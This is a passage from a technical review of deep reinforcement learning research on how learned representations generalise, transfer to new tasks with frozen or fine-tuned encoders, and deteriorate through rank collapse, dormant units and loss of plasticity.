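Distillation therefore looks like a useful remedy, but the experiment doesn't show that TD learning caused the original problem. Students train without TD errors and on fixed targets, and Lyle and colleagues credit both differences. The PPO teachers were also not the most table-like agents in the study. Distilling DAAC's policy network, which receives no gradients from the value network, would be more informative. If its students improved just as much, removing TD gradients could not be the main reason distillation helps.

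### Networks with learned Fourier features

Fourier features give designers some control over how far updates spread. Li and Pathak (2021), in *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features*, replaced a network's first layer with one that outputs the inputs themselves, along with sines and cosines of weighted sums of the inputs. The weights set the frequencies, with larger weights giving higher frequencies, and they change during training instead of being chosen by the designer as in a fixed Fourier basis.

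The starting weights are random, with a standard deviation of σ. For a simplified, infinitely wide network whose inputs all have length 1, Li and Pathak prove that the overlap between the gradients of two inputs a distance D apart is

(2 − D²/2) exp(−σ²D²/2)

At D = 1, updating one state's value changes the other's by about 75 percent as much if σ = 0.1, 45 percent as much if σ = 1, and less than 1 percent as much if σ = 3.

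Li and Pathak used small values of σ so that the network would learn smooth functions and ignore noise in the bootstrapped targets. On eight simulated robot tasks, their Fourier agents did clearly better than ordinary agents on six and slightly better on two. Without a target network, ordinary agents failed on every task, while the Fourier agents still learned well on most, though not on the high-dimensional Humanoid task. Taken at face value, these results suggest that agents need smoother features rather than more local ones.

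However, the networks may not have stayed smooth. Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, compared this design with a similar one by Yang and colleagues, who had credited their gains to high frequencies. In both designs, the frequencies rose during training to about the same level, almost regardless of where they started, whereas Li and Pathak had reported that the spread of the weights stayed close to its initial value.

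High frequencies let a network quickly fit sharp changes in value, but they also make it sensitive to small changes in its input. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues added a medium amount of noise to the observations at test time, the advantage of Fourier features disappeared. In a task where a four-legged robot learns to run, the Fourier agent scored higher than the ReLU agent with little or no noise. With medium noise, it scored about 250 and the ReLU agent about 400.

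Weight decay, which penalises large weights, made the Fourier agents more robust. With it, they matched ReLU agents trained without weight decay on six of eight tasks. Early in training, they also scored higher on two tasks, quadruped running and humanoid running. But weight decay also improved the ReLU agents, which were then at least as good as the Fourier agents on every task. These tests measured robustness to noise in a familiar environment, which is a narrower kind of generalisation than playing new levels.

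### Do the two lines of evidence conflict?

Much of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues counted interference only when an update raised the average squared TD error. Bengio and colleagues measured the overlap between gradients and the average effect on neighbouring states. Update rank counts how many different patterns of change the updates produce, so it is a poor measure of how far each change spreads to other states. In the tile-coded corridor, an update at A changes the value of B half as much as it changes the value of A, yet the update rank is the highest possible.

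A network can therefore resemble a lookup table by one measure even though its updates affect other states. The policy churn in DoubleDQN, for instance, may require only small changes in value. An update can also spread to many unrelated states while doing almost nothing useful for nearby ones.

The tests also measure different things. In mountain car or a standard Atari game, an agent is usually tested in the environment it trained in, so memorising does little harm and local features can help. An agent that has memorised its training levels does badly on Procgen's new ones. This explains how elephant units can improve DQN's Atari scores even if DQN already generalises too little to do well on new levels.

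How much an agent generalises also depends on the stage of training. Lyle and colleagues' DQN agents began with a low update rank and later became table-like, so the same network could generalise too much early in training and too little later. The stage of training can't explain everything, though, since Schaul and colleagues still found high churn after 50 million frames.

The two problems may also be linked, because wide generalisation can make bootstrapping unstable. Lyle and colleagues showed this with a ring of 50 states, where the agent always moves to the next state and earns a reward in only one. They updated the values of 40 states and used a formula to set how far each update spread. With narrow spread, the estimates fitted the 40 training states but stayed at zero in the other ten. With very wide spread and γ = 0.99, they diverged under TD learning but not when the targets were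 complete returns. Under TD, the target for the last training state depends on a state that never gets an update of its own, so errors in that state's estimate can feed back into training. A network may therefore have to give up some generalisation to learn stably by TD.

Recent work adds another way for wide spread to do harm. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe what they call a self-reinforcing trap:

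1. An action earns a reward, and the update raises its value in the current state.
2. The next state has similar features, so the same action's value rises there too.
3. Q-learning uses the highest value in the next state as its target, and that value now often belongs to the same action.
4. The higher target raises the action's value in the first state again.

If the agent keeps replaying one such transition, the value approaches r/(1 − γ). For a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 100, even if the agent can collect the reward only once.

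The evidence that this happens in practice is weaker. In the Atari game Alien, Chen and colleagues found that the best action in the next state matched the previous action far more often than expected by chance. But a good player often repeats an action, for instance when moving along a corridor, and the count included transitions without a reward.

Theory hasn't settled the dispute either. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) extend the theory of infinitely wide networks to TD learning with changing batches of data. They prove that the gradient overlap between any two inputs in such networks stays constant during training. The theory can therefore describe how a given amount of overlap affects learning, but it can't explain why DQN's updates become more table-like, because that requires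 the overlap to change.

### Why might DQN features still transfer better?

Halvagal and colleagues found better transfer between Atari games for DQN than for PPO, which is surprising if value-based training encourages memorisation. But they let the network keep training on the new game, whereas Lyle and colleagues tested agents on new levels without further training, so the two results concern different abilities. A network whose updates interfere less with each other could generalise poorly at first and still be a good starting point for learning.

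A network can also have a high update rank while grouping symmetric states together. Very few pairs of cells in the labyrinth were symmetric, so a network could treat the two cells in each of those pairs alike and still update most cells differently.

The amount of pretraining is a less likely explanation, because Halvagal and colleagues transferred their networks after 10 million steps, and Lyle and colleagues saw DQN's update rank rise within the first 7 million frames. The transfer results are also uncertain. Measuring update rank in the transferred networks would show whether the agents that transferred well were also table-like.

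## Which learned representations transfer to new tasks?

Halvagal and colleagues let the encoder keep training on each new game, so DQN's gains could have come from reusable features or just from a good starting point for learning different ones. Wang and colleagues removed this ambiguity by freezing the encoder, so a new agent must learn with the old features unchanged. If it learns faster than an agent that starts from scratch, the representation has transferred.

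### One maze and 173 goals

A DQN agent learns to reach one goal in the 15 by 15 maze. Wang and colleagues save its encoder once the agent has finished 100 episodes in a row within 100 steps each. They freeze the encoder, attach a new value network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and train only that network on a new goal for 100,000 steps. They repeat this with each of the 173 open cells as the goal, including the original one. The image shows the agent's position but not the goal, so the agent must find each goal through its reward. An agent's score is the sum of its average returns at regular checkpoints, which favours fast learning as well as good final play.

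The encoders end in one of three kinds of layer:

- ReLU, with 32 features
- a large ReLU layer, with 640 features
- FTA, which spreads 32 units over 20 bins each and so also has 640 features

Each agent trains with one side task or none. The task can be to reconstruct the image, or to predict the next state's features, successor features, the reward, the agent's coordinates, the values for a goal at the centre of the maze, or the values for five goals at the centre and corners. Another option, augmented temporal contrast, trains the encoder to give similar features to images three steps apart.

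Three layers and nine side-task options make 27 combinations. FTA without a side task used four bin widths instead of one, which brings the total to 30 agent specifications. Five training runs of each gave 150 representations, and testing each on 173 goals gave 25,950 agent-task pairs. These pairs are far from independent, since every encoder learned the same goal in the same maze.

The main baseline is an agent that trains an entire network from scratch on the new goal. A second baseline uses a frozen random encoder, to check whether training improved the features. A third has no encoder and feeds the image directly into the value network, to check whether a smaller network is enough to speed up learning.

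To rank the goals by similarity to the training goal, Wang and colleagues compute the best policy for each goal and the successor representation of every cell under that policy. They join these into one long list per goal and take its inner product with the training goal's list. A corridor of three cells shows how this works, with C as the training goal and a discount factor of 0.5:

| Start | Visits to A, B, C if the goal is C | If the goal is B | If the goal is A |
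|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5, 0.25) | (1, 0.5, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 0.5) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.5, 1) | (0.25, 0.5, 1) |
| Similarity to goal C | 3.56 | 3.25 | 3 |

Goals that require similar routes get a high similarity score. A cell just behind a wall can therefore score lower than one farther away in a straight line.

### ReLU features helped nearby, FTA features almost everywhere

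Many ReLU representations did very well on the goals most similar to the training goal, even better than FTA. On less similar goals, they performed much worse than the agent that learned from scratch, and some were nearly as bad as the agent with no encoder. Without a side task, ReLU features hurt performance on average.

Almost all FTA representations beat learning from scratch, whether or not they were trained with an auxiliary task, and they worked about as well for distant goals as for near ones. Their baseline was also harder to beat, because an FTA agent learned faster from scratch than a ReLU agent.

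The large ReLU layer did better than the small one but worse than FTA, and it also fell below the baseline on distant goals. It had as many features as FTA, a value network of the same size, and more weights for producing the features, so a shortage of features or weights doesn't explain why it did worse than FTA.

More likely, the ReLU encoders had specialised, giving similar features to cells at the same distance from the training goal. This does little harm if the goal moves one cell, but if it moves across the maze, the value network may be unable to tell those cells apart. Specialised features have low diversity, and the ReLU features scored much lower on diversity than the FTA features, which fits this explanation.

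The effect of a side task depended on the activation function. Predicting successor features gave some of the best FTA representations and some of the worst ReLU ones. Predicting values for five other goals gave the best ReLU representations but made FTA's worse. That side task also prepares the encoder for the new tasks, which are all goals in the same maze. Even so, no side task made ReLU features transfer to the less similar goals. Reconstructing the image and predicting the reward were generally not useful. Augmented temporal contrast worked well, but ReLU agents did about as well with only its random image shifts.

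### No transfer with a linear value function

All of these results depend on a value network with hidden layers. When Wang and colleagues tried a linear value function, the kind designers usually put on top of tile coding or a Fourier basis, no learned representation transferred. The frozen features did no better than a network trained from scratch with a linear head, whatever the activation function or side task.

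So the encoders did not learn a replacement for a fixed basis, even for other goals in the same small maze. A designer who uses a fixed basis expects to approximate the value function with a weighted sum of its features. Here the new value network had to compute further features from the frozen ones, which suggests that the encoder had learned only part of the representation needed. Wang and colleagues suggest that reusable features may form in earlier layers of a network.

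The small ReLU layer may have failed because a weighted sum of its 32 features can produce only a small share of the possible value functions over 173 cells. But FTA failed too, with 640 features, and an earlier experiment shows that a linear head can fail even when the right weights exist.

In *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, Tyo and Lipton (2020) trained Rainbow agents on the Atari games Berzerk, Krull and River Raid. They copied the first four of a network's five layers into a new agent, froze them, and trained only the linear output layer. On River Raid, no new agent learned a useful policy, even when the frozen layers came from an agent that had mastered River Raid. The original agent's output weights would have solved the task, but training did not find them. On Krull, agents with frozen layers learned faster and reached a higher final score than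 agents trained from scratch, but on Berzerk they did no better. With only three runs per condition, the details are uncertain, but the River Raid result means that features may contain the necessary information even when a linear output layer fails to learn the task from them.

Linear heads have worked on other learned features, including proto-value networks and the sparse encoders that Liu and colleagues trained in 2018. In *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer* (2026), agents with linear value functions adapted to a new goal faster with features based on the successor representation than with a separate feature for every state. Separate features are a weak baseline, though, because they don't let an agent generalize from one state to another.

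A linear head may work better with features that describe how states are connected, not just their distance from one goal. This can't be the whole explanation, because one of the side tasks in the maze was to predict successor features, and a linear head still failed. But those successor features were based on the agent's current best policy for the training goal, which doesn't reliably show where an agent would go if the goal were elsewhere.

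### Which properties went with good transfer?

Wang and colleagues scored their representations on six properties and compared these scores with the representations' average performance on the new goals with the nonlinear value network. The best representations had high complexity reduction, meaning that values changed gradually as the features changed. They also had medium orthogonality and sparsity, and medium to high dynamics awareness, meaning that successive states had fairly similar features.

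Complexity reduction and diversity had the clearest relationship with transfer. Among ReLU representations, low scores on either property were associated with poor performance. Every FTA representation scored higher on both properties than every ReLU representation, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this is the main reason FTA transferred so well. But because the two groups don't overlap on these properties, any other difference between the activation functions could equally be the cause. The two properties were also strongly correlated, so they aren't independent evidence.

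The trend seems to reverse within the FTA group, where the three representations that transferred best were among the lowest in complexity reduction, diversity and sparsity. Sparsity alone did not predict transfer either. The sparsest representations used ReLU, and among ReLU representations sparsity had no clear link to transfer.

The best representations rarely had extreme values of any property. This is plausible because too little overlap between states' features prevents helpful generalisation, while too much makes the states hard to tell apart. Very high dynamics awareness would make neighbouring cells nearly indistinguishable, even when the agent needs to act differently in them.

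Chance would often produce the same pattern, though. If a property had nothing to do with transfer, there would still be about a 51 percent chance that none of the three best representations fell in its top or bottom tenth. Wang and colleagues say only that the representations their agents happened to learn transferred worse when orthogonality was very high or very low, and they don't recommend aiming for a medium level.

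The most informative comparison is between encoders trained with and without the five extra goals as a side task. With ReLU, the side task increased dynamics awareness and raised orthogonality from very low to moderate. With FTA, it reduced dynamics awareness and made orthogonality extremely high. Transfer improved with ReLU and got worse with FTA, as the general pattern would predict. But the side task changed several properties at once, and nobody knows why it affected the two activation functions so differently.

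### Changing sparsity on purpose

Showing that a property causes transfer requires changing that property and nothing else, because a correlation across trained encoders can't establish cause. Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026) made such a change for a form of sparsity in *Sparse-TD-JEPA*.

They started from *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025), a method for solving new tasks without further training. Its encoders learn from recorded experience without rewards, by predicting the features of states that various policies will reach. The agent also learns a large family of policies in advance, one for each possible list of reward weights. For a new task, it receives a sample of states labelled with their rewards, finds the weights that best predict those rewards from the features, and uses the matching policy.

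If most features are unrelated to the new reward, the fit will still give them some weight because of chance correlations in the sample. To concentrate the useful information in fewer features, Nakshbandi and colleagues scaled every feature vector to the same length and penalized the sum of its absolute values. Because the length is fixed, the network can reduce the penalty only by making some features small relative to others. With two features and a length of √2, for example, the vector (1, 1) has a penalty of 2, while (√2, 0) has a penalty of about 1.41.

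The penalty improved average performance in all 13 groups of simulated robot tasks. In the four locomotion and movement groups, the average return rose from 661 to 714 out of a possible 1,000. In the nine navigation and manipulation groups, the success rate rose from 38.0 to 48.4 percent.

This is better evidence for sparsity than the maze provides, with some reservations. The scores without the penalty match those that Bagatella and colleagues had published a year earlier, so the new study probably reused them instead of running both versions side by side. The proposed mechanism also may not explain every improvement. The sparse encoder's reward estimates usually tracked progress towards the goal more closely, but in one large navigation maze the difference was not significant, even though the success rate rose from 57.2 to 70.6 percent. The penalty also favours small values, not necessarily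 the exact zeros that Wang and colleagues counted.

### Rainbow across Atari game modes

Many Atari cartridges include several versions, or modes, of the same game. In Freeway, for example, a chicken crosses a busy road, and other modes add trucks, heavier traffic or vehicles with varying speeds. Wang and colleagues used these modes to repeat their test with a stronger agent on Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout.

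Rainbow was trained on each game's default mode for 200 million frames, and its three convolutional layers, which output 3,136 features, were then frozen. A new value network with hidden layers of 512 units was trained on these features in another mode for 10 million frames. Over 15 runs, agents with the frozen features generally did better than agents trained from scratch, even in Freeway modes with quite different traffic.

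Agents with a frozen random encoder generally failed to learn. Norton did train PPO agents to play Pong on top of such an encoder, but gave them at least 200 million steps.

Training changed most properties in the expected direction. Orthogonality and sparsity rose significantly, to higher levels than in the maze, and diversity rose slightly. The largest change was in complexity reduction, which is higher when the average slope of the values is lower:

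| Game | Average slope, random encoder | Average slope, trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 4.178 | 0.029 |
| Space Invaders | 6.908 | 0.228 |
| Breakout | 6.034 | 0.229 |

Some of this drop could simply reflect a change in the scale of the features.

Dynamics awareness did not follow the pattern from the maze, ending at a medium to low level in all three games. Training raised it in Freeway but lowered it significantly in Space Invaders and Breakout, where the random encoders had started fairly high. Wang and colleagues suggest that this has to do with how the games work. The maze's walls and Freeway's traffic behave the same way whatever the agent does, while in Space Invaders and Breakout a good player gradually destroys most of what is on the screen. Features can still transfer well without high dynamics awareness.

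The Atari test provides weaker evidence about which properties of a representation help it transfer than about whether it transfers. It compares trained encoders with random ones, and training changes many properties at once. To find out which properties matter in Atari, researchers would need to compare many different trained encoders, as in the maze.

Halvagal and colleagues found that their agents lost the benefit of pretraining when it lasted 200 million steps, and they suspect that the networks had become worse at learning. Rainbow's features may have stayed useful after such long training because the encoder was frozen and didn't have to learn anything more. Rainbow's tasks were also easier to transfer between, because two modes of a game have much more in common than Pong and Breakout.

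### Do features transfer, or behaviour?

Earlier work had reported that agents generalised poorly to new modes of the same game. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the default modes of four games for 50 million frames and tested the agents on nine other versions without further training. In Freeway, the agents scored 31.4 on the default mode but 15.8 on a version where the only change was that some cars varied their speed. An agent trained on that version from the start scored 29.9. The agents trained on the default mode scored 0.2 on a version with buses and faster, heavier traffic.

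This shows that the agents' behaviour didn't generalise, but their features might still have been useful. Farebrother and colleagues therefore let the networks continue training on the new versions. They got the best results from networks pretrained with dropout and a penalty on large weights, both of which discourage memorisation. In one experiment they kept only the convolutional layers and replaced the later layers with new ones, and in another they kept the whole network. In both, all the weights continued to train. The table shows average scores after 10 million frames on the new version, next to those of an ordinary DQN agent trained from scratch.

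| New version | From scratch | Convolutional layers kept | Whole network kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, buses and heavier traffic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.2 |
| Freeway, varying speeds | 4.4 | 7.3 | 22.6 |
| Breakout, invisible bricks | 17.7 | 4.3 | 48.2 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 204 | 669 | 702 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 327 | 405 | 323 |

In Space Invaders, the convolutional layers account for nearly all of the early gain from transfer, so the agent must have learned reusable features. In Freeway and Breakout, only transferring the whole network gave a large head start. Rewards are rare in the harder Freeway mode, and Farebrother and colleagues think the old network helped mainly because it already tended to move the chicken upwards, so the new agent found rewards sooner. That would be a transfer of behaviour rather than of features. In Hero, a maze game, the old behaviour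 seems not to have helped at first.

Wang and colleagues did get useful features from Freeway, but they used a stronger agent that had trained on the default mode for four times as long. Their design also avoids inherited behaviour, because the new value network starts with random weights.

In the largest study of game modes, *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022), Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues used all 72 versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. They trained a variant of Rainbow on the default version of each game, then continued training the whole network on the other versions for 10 million steps. This usually worked better than training a new network for the same time or using the old one unchanged, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the learned representation rather than the rest of the network. The results varied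 a lot between versions, and a combination of changes to a game could have a very different effect from the same changes made separately. The scores may be somewhat optimistic because they come from the three best agents in each hyperparameter search.

Rusu and colleagues also tested every trained agent on every other version of its game. The default version was often not the best one to learn first, particularly for versions that combined many changes. Wang and colleagues trained all their encoders on a single goal or a default mode, so a different starting task might have changed which representations looked good.

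Transfer can also work in only one direction. When Tyo and Lipton copied and froze just the first two layers, features from Berzerk helped on Krull, but features from Krull did not help on Berzerk. Neither did Berzerk's own features, so learning good features may not be the hard part of that game. The similarity ranking in the maze can't capture this asymmetry, because an inner product is the same in both directions.

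### Frozen or fine-tuned?

Freezing the copied layers isolates what their features contribute, but Tyo and Lipton found that agents usually did better when those layers were fine-tuned on the new task. On River Raid, all six of their agents with frozen layers did worse than an agent trained from scratch, compared with two of six with fine-tuned layers.

In more recent studies, whether a representation transfers depends heavily on how the encoder learned it. Bagatella and colleagues took encoders pretrained on images without rewards and used them to train agents on four simulated robot tasks. These agents learned much faster than agents trained from scratch, and freezing the encoder often made little difference. The test was fairly demanding because the chosen tasks left a lot to learn.

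*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) also found little loss from freezing pretrained encoders when it compared five designs for PPO on a task called Ant Tag. The best design scored 0.87 frozen and 0.89 fine-tuned, and no design's frozen and fine-tuned scores differed by more than 0.04. But the encoders had been pretrained on information chosen for Ant Tag, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to new tasks.

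Freezing the features reduced performance much more when they came from a general-purpose vision model. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports a success rate of 97.0 percent on a set of robot tasks when the vision encoder was fine-tuned and 77.2 percent when it was frozen. A randomly initialised encoder trained on the robot tasks reached 78.1 percent, so pretraining gave no benefit without fine-tuning. Linear probes also recovered much less information relevant to the robot's actions from the frozen features. The result doesn't contradict the maze experiment, because the pretrained encoder had not learned through reinforcement learning, but it shows that features that are good for recognising images can be poor for control.

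Features can also transfer between two predictions in the same game. In *Short-to-Long* (2026), one learner estimates values over a short horizon and passes its features to a second learner, which estimates values over a long horizon. On Qbert and Phoenix, this raised the return during training by 17 to 26 percent on average, depending on which features the second learner received. It helped in all eight paired runs. The baseline had only one learner, so the additional network may account for part of the gain.

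*Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) separated the encoder from the policy in a robot experiment, much as the maze study did. It combined a frozen pretrained encoder with a new, untrained policy on two tasks. The value network's error during training was about half as large as it was without the pretrained encoder, and almost as low as when the policy was pretrained too. This suggests that most of the benefit for value learning came from the features, although each task had only one run and a lower value error doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

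In the same experiments, freezing the encoder preserved the features for the original tasks but did not ensure that the policy kept using them correctly. When a pretrained policy kept learning on top of the frozen encoder, its success rate on those tasks fell from 92.5 percent to about 7 percent.

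## Do representations deteriorate as training continues?

Unlike a tile coder's features, a network's features keep changing while its encoder trains, and they can get worse. Researchers have reported four kinds of decline. The features can come to span only a few independent directions, the network can become slower at fitting new targets, its units can stop activating, and in PPO the representation sometimes collapses along with the agent's score. Researchers often call all four "loss of plasticity", although plasticity strictly means the ability to keep learning from new data.

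These symptoms often appear together in a failing agent, so it is hard to tell which causes the failure. Recent experiments suggest that some are less harmful than they first looked.

### Falling rank under bootstrapping

Kumar and colleagues trained DQN on fixed datasets of recorded Atari play and tracked the effective rank of the last hidden layer. After initial learning, the rank fell, often to between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 features, and scores generally fell with it. Training on four times as much data did not prevent this. Agents that collected their own data showed the same decline, and it came earlier when they made more updates per step of experience.

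Two control experiments suggested that bootstrapping caused the rank to fall. In a gridworld, the rank still fell when the network was reinitialized before each round of fitting, so weights carried over from earlier rounds were not the cause. The rank did not collapse when a network instead learned the values of a fixed policy from complete returns, without bootstrapping.

The proposed mechanism is that small losses build up from round to round. With a limited number of updates, the network fits some patterns in the targets better than others, and the next targets are computed from this imperfect fit. Suppose each round captures 90 percent of one pattern and 50 percent of another. The rewards contain both patterns with strength 1, every state leads back to itself, and γ is 0.99, so the true values contain both with strength 100. The network's values contain them with strengths 0.9 and 0.5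 after one round, and about 8.3 and 1.0 after many rounds, when the strengths have settled. The second pattern is then much weaker relative to the first than it was after one round.

Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version of this for the map from rewards to values, not for the features. They also prove that, in networks without activation functions, the rank of the features falls once the targets are close to the network's previous estimates, which happens when the values are nearly right.

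### Losing the ability to fit new targets

A more direct test is to give the network something new to learn. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) copied networks at different points in training, trained each copy on new targets for a fixed number of updates, and measured the remaining error. The targets were the outputs of a randomly initialised network, so they were unrelated to the game.

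They first tested this without an agent, by training networks to fit 30 such sets of targets in a row on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Smaller networks got worse at fitting the targets as the series went on, while networks with about a million weights got better. They then tested DQN, Rainbow and a third value-based agent on Atari games. In most games, later copies were modestly worse at fitting the new targets than earlier ones.

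Representations can deteriorate because training gives similar features to inputs with similar targets. This can help on the current targets, but if the next ones differ, the network has to distinguish inputs it has just learned to represent similarly. An agent faces many such changes because its policy and bootstrapped targets keep changing.

The decline was largest in games with rare rewards. There, the features of all states sometimes shrank towards zero, as Lyle and Rowland's earlier theory predicts for agents that receive no reward. In a version of Pong with sparser rewards, one agent made progress only after its features had recovered from such a collapse. In games where Rainbow plays worse than people, agents with few independent features scored less than half the human average, and agents with more tended to score higher. Lyle and colleagues conclude that an agent needs enough independent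 features to learn, but that having them doesn't guarantee learning. Causation could also run the other way, since an agent that never finds a reward scores badly and its training does little to make it represent states differently.

### Dormant units

Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units rose steadily while DQN trained. To find out why, they trained an image classifier and periodically shuffled its labels. The number of dormant units jumped at each shuffle but fell over time when the labels were fixed. Dormant units also accumulated in agents that learned from a fixed dataset, but not when the targets were fixed too. Moving targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs.

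Most units that became dormant stayed dormant, and removing them during training did not affect the agent's score. Dormant units therefore contribute almost nothing to current behaviour, so any harm must come from what they can no longer learn. Sokar and colleagues tested this by training a DQN network with many dormant units to imitate a better agent. The network's performance got worse, while a fresh network given the same task kept improving. But the two networks differed in more than their dormant units, so this test can't show that the dormant units caused the decline.

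### The collapse of PPO's features

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) found in *No Representation, No Trust* that PPO often fails suddenly, even though collecting fresh data and limiting how much each update can change the policy should protect it. They trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, using both ReLU and tanh networks for the robots. The weighted sums entering the policy's last hidden layer grew in every case. The rank of that layer's features eventually fell in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot set-ups. The agent's score collapsed in three games and three robot tasks.

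More passes over each batch of data made the collapse happen earlier. Afterwards, nearly all units in the layer were dead, so the policy gave the same action probabilities in every state. In the Atari game Phoenix, the separate value network still had a high rank at that point, so the value network had not caused the collapse.

Clipping does not prevent this because it acts on each state separately, on the assumption that an update for one state barely changes the others. Suppose only one unit is still active, and its output is 1 in state x and 2 in state y. A good action has a probability of 0.5 in both states, and clipping should stop that probability from rising above 0.6.

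1. Each update has a larger effect in y, so the probability there reaches 0.6 first, and the samples from y stop pushing it up.
2. The samples from x keep raising the weight that both states share until the probability in x is also 0.6.
3. By then the probability in y is 0.69, which is 1.38 times its old value and well outside the limit of 1.2.

If the two feature vectors were orthogonal, training the head on x could not change the policy in y. In the real agents, the ratios strayed furthest from the permitted range around the time of the collapse. While the representation was still rich, the ratios had no clear relationship to its rank. The failure of clipping can therefore explain how a poor representation becomes useless, but not why it became poor.

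### Do rank and dormancy predict failure?

Gulcehre and colleagues found that the link between rank and score disappeared across a wide range of settings. They also concluded that bootstrapping alone can't account for the fall in rank. Their DQN agents went through up to three phases. The rank dropped to a minimum while the agents learned simple behaviour, and they then learned behaviour that earned high returns, so a low rank early in training is a normal part of learning. In the third phase, some agents lost capacity and performed worse.

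The other measures don't always agree either. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* reports cases in which a network became worse at fitting new targets even as its rank rose. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that networks often lose plasticity without having saturated units, such as ReLU units stuck at zero, so counting dead units can miss the problem.

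The most detailed test so far is *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, September 2026), which analysed 612 training runs, mostly of soft actor-critic, on five simulated robot tasks. The runs used 2 to 16 updates per step of experience and value networks with 2,048 units per layer and no normalisation, a combination that often makes value estimates grow out of control. Each run stopped automatically if its value estimates or their errors exploded.

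In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot learns to run, more than three quarters of the value network's units became dormant at 16 updates per step. The rank also fell as learning began. But the agents kept improving through 60,000 steps, their value estimates stayed in the hundreds, and the guard stopped none of them.

On two other tasks, the guard stopped 31 of 64 Walker2d runs and 11 of 32 Ant runs within 80,000 steps, even though all runs on each task used identical settings, with four updates per step. The table shows how well three measurements at step 15,000 predicted which runs the guard would stop. A perfect predictor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

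| Measurement | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the value estimates | 0.780 | 0.978 |
| Fall in rank after learning started | 0.792 | 0.935 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.381 | 0.372 |

Dormancy did not usefully predict failure. The later fall in rank predicted it about as well as the growth of the values did, and started at about the same time. The experiment therefore distinguishes divergence from dormancy and from the early fall in rank, but not from the later fall. The Ant result is also weak evidence about useful learning, because no Ant agent in that group ever earned a positive return.

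Deterioration can do harm even when it is recoverable. Periodically resetting the value network improved the final return in all six pairs of HalfCheetah runs that Bu and colleagues compared. In one HalfCheetah run that continued to 200,000 steps, the value estimates passed 1,000 and the agent ended below half its best return, although the guard never stopped the run. These problems may be less common in smaller networks. With 256 units per layer and smaller batches, none of 24 Walker2d runs diverged within 40,000 steps, even at 16 updates per step.

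### Where the dormant units are

Dormant units can be concentrated in one part of an agent, which a single percentage for the whole agent doesn't show. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) enlarged agents for difficult simulated robot tasks from about 4.5 million weights to 109 million. Dormant units accumulated in the large value networks, but the policy networks showed little decline. The rank of the value network's features also fell as the network grew, meaning that the larger network used fewer independent features.

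In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) looked at individual layers in PPO agents that played Procgen games at different image resolutions. Their standard encoder, Impala, turns its final grid of features into one long list, so raising the resolution from 64 to 112 pixels per side roughly triples the number of weights in the next layer. A variant called Impoola averages each feature over the whole grid, which keeps that number the same.

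On easy levels, the share of dormant units in Impala rose with resolution. On hard levels it fell slightly, perhaps because a harder task uses more of the network. Impoola had fewer dormant units in both settings. The layers with especially high shares were in the first of the three convolutional blocks, far from the layer that had grown, so studies that measure only the last hidden layer would miss this kind of decline. Trumpp and colleagues suspect the oversized layer disturbs the gradients that reach these early layers.

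Impoola's best score on new levels was 28 percent higher than Impala's. Averaging changes both the number of weights and the information that reaches the heads, so the comparison doesn't show that fewer dormant units caused the improvement.

### What happens when researchers treat the symptoms?

Raising the rank directly has had mixed results. Kumar and colleagues added a penalty equal to the square of the largest singular value minus the square of the smallest, which pushes the features to use all directions more evenly. With fixed Atari datasets, the penalty improved DQN in all 16 games, by a median of 74.5 percent, and improved CQL, a method designed for such datasets, in 11. For agents that collected their own data, the median score rose 20.6 percent with Rainbow but fell 11.5 percent with DQN. Kumar and colleagues say the penalty treats a symptom rather than the root cause.

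Lyle and colleagues designed InFeR to preserve the network's initial flexibility. It adds ten outputs to the network and trains them to keep reproducing a scaled-up version of their initial values. InFeR improved Rainbow on average across 57 Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, a DQN variant that had never scored a point without InFeR overtook ordinary Rainbow late in training with it. InFeR also slowed learning in some games, including Asteroids, but widening the last hidden layer reduced or removed this slowdown.

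Lyle and colleagues tested whether the value head only needed more varied features by giving it the outputs of a fixed random network alongside the learned features. This did not help. The random outputs presumably added independent directions, so a shortage of such directions at the last layer can't have been the whole problem. InFeR must have worked by changing how the encoder trained.

Sokar and colleagues proposed ReDo, which periodically gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. This barely changes the network's output but lets the unit learn again. On 17 Atari games with four times DQN's usual number of updates, ReDo worked better than weight decay or periodically resetting the last hidden layer. Recycling randomly chosen units, or the most active ones, made performance collapse. Removing dormant units had no effect but reviving them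 helped, so the agents seem to have had too few units that could still learn.

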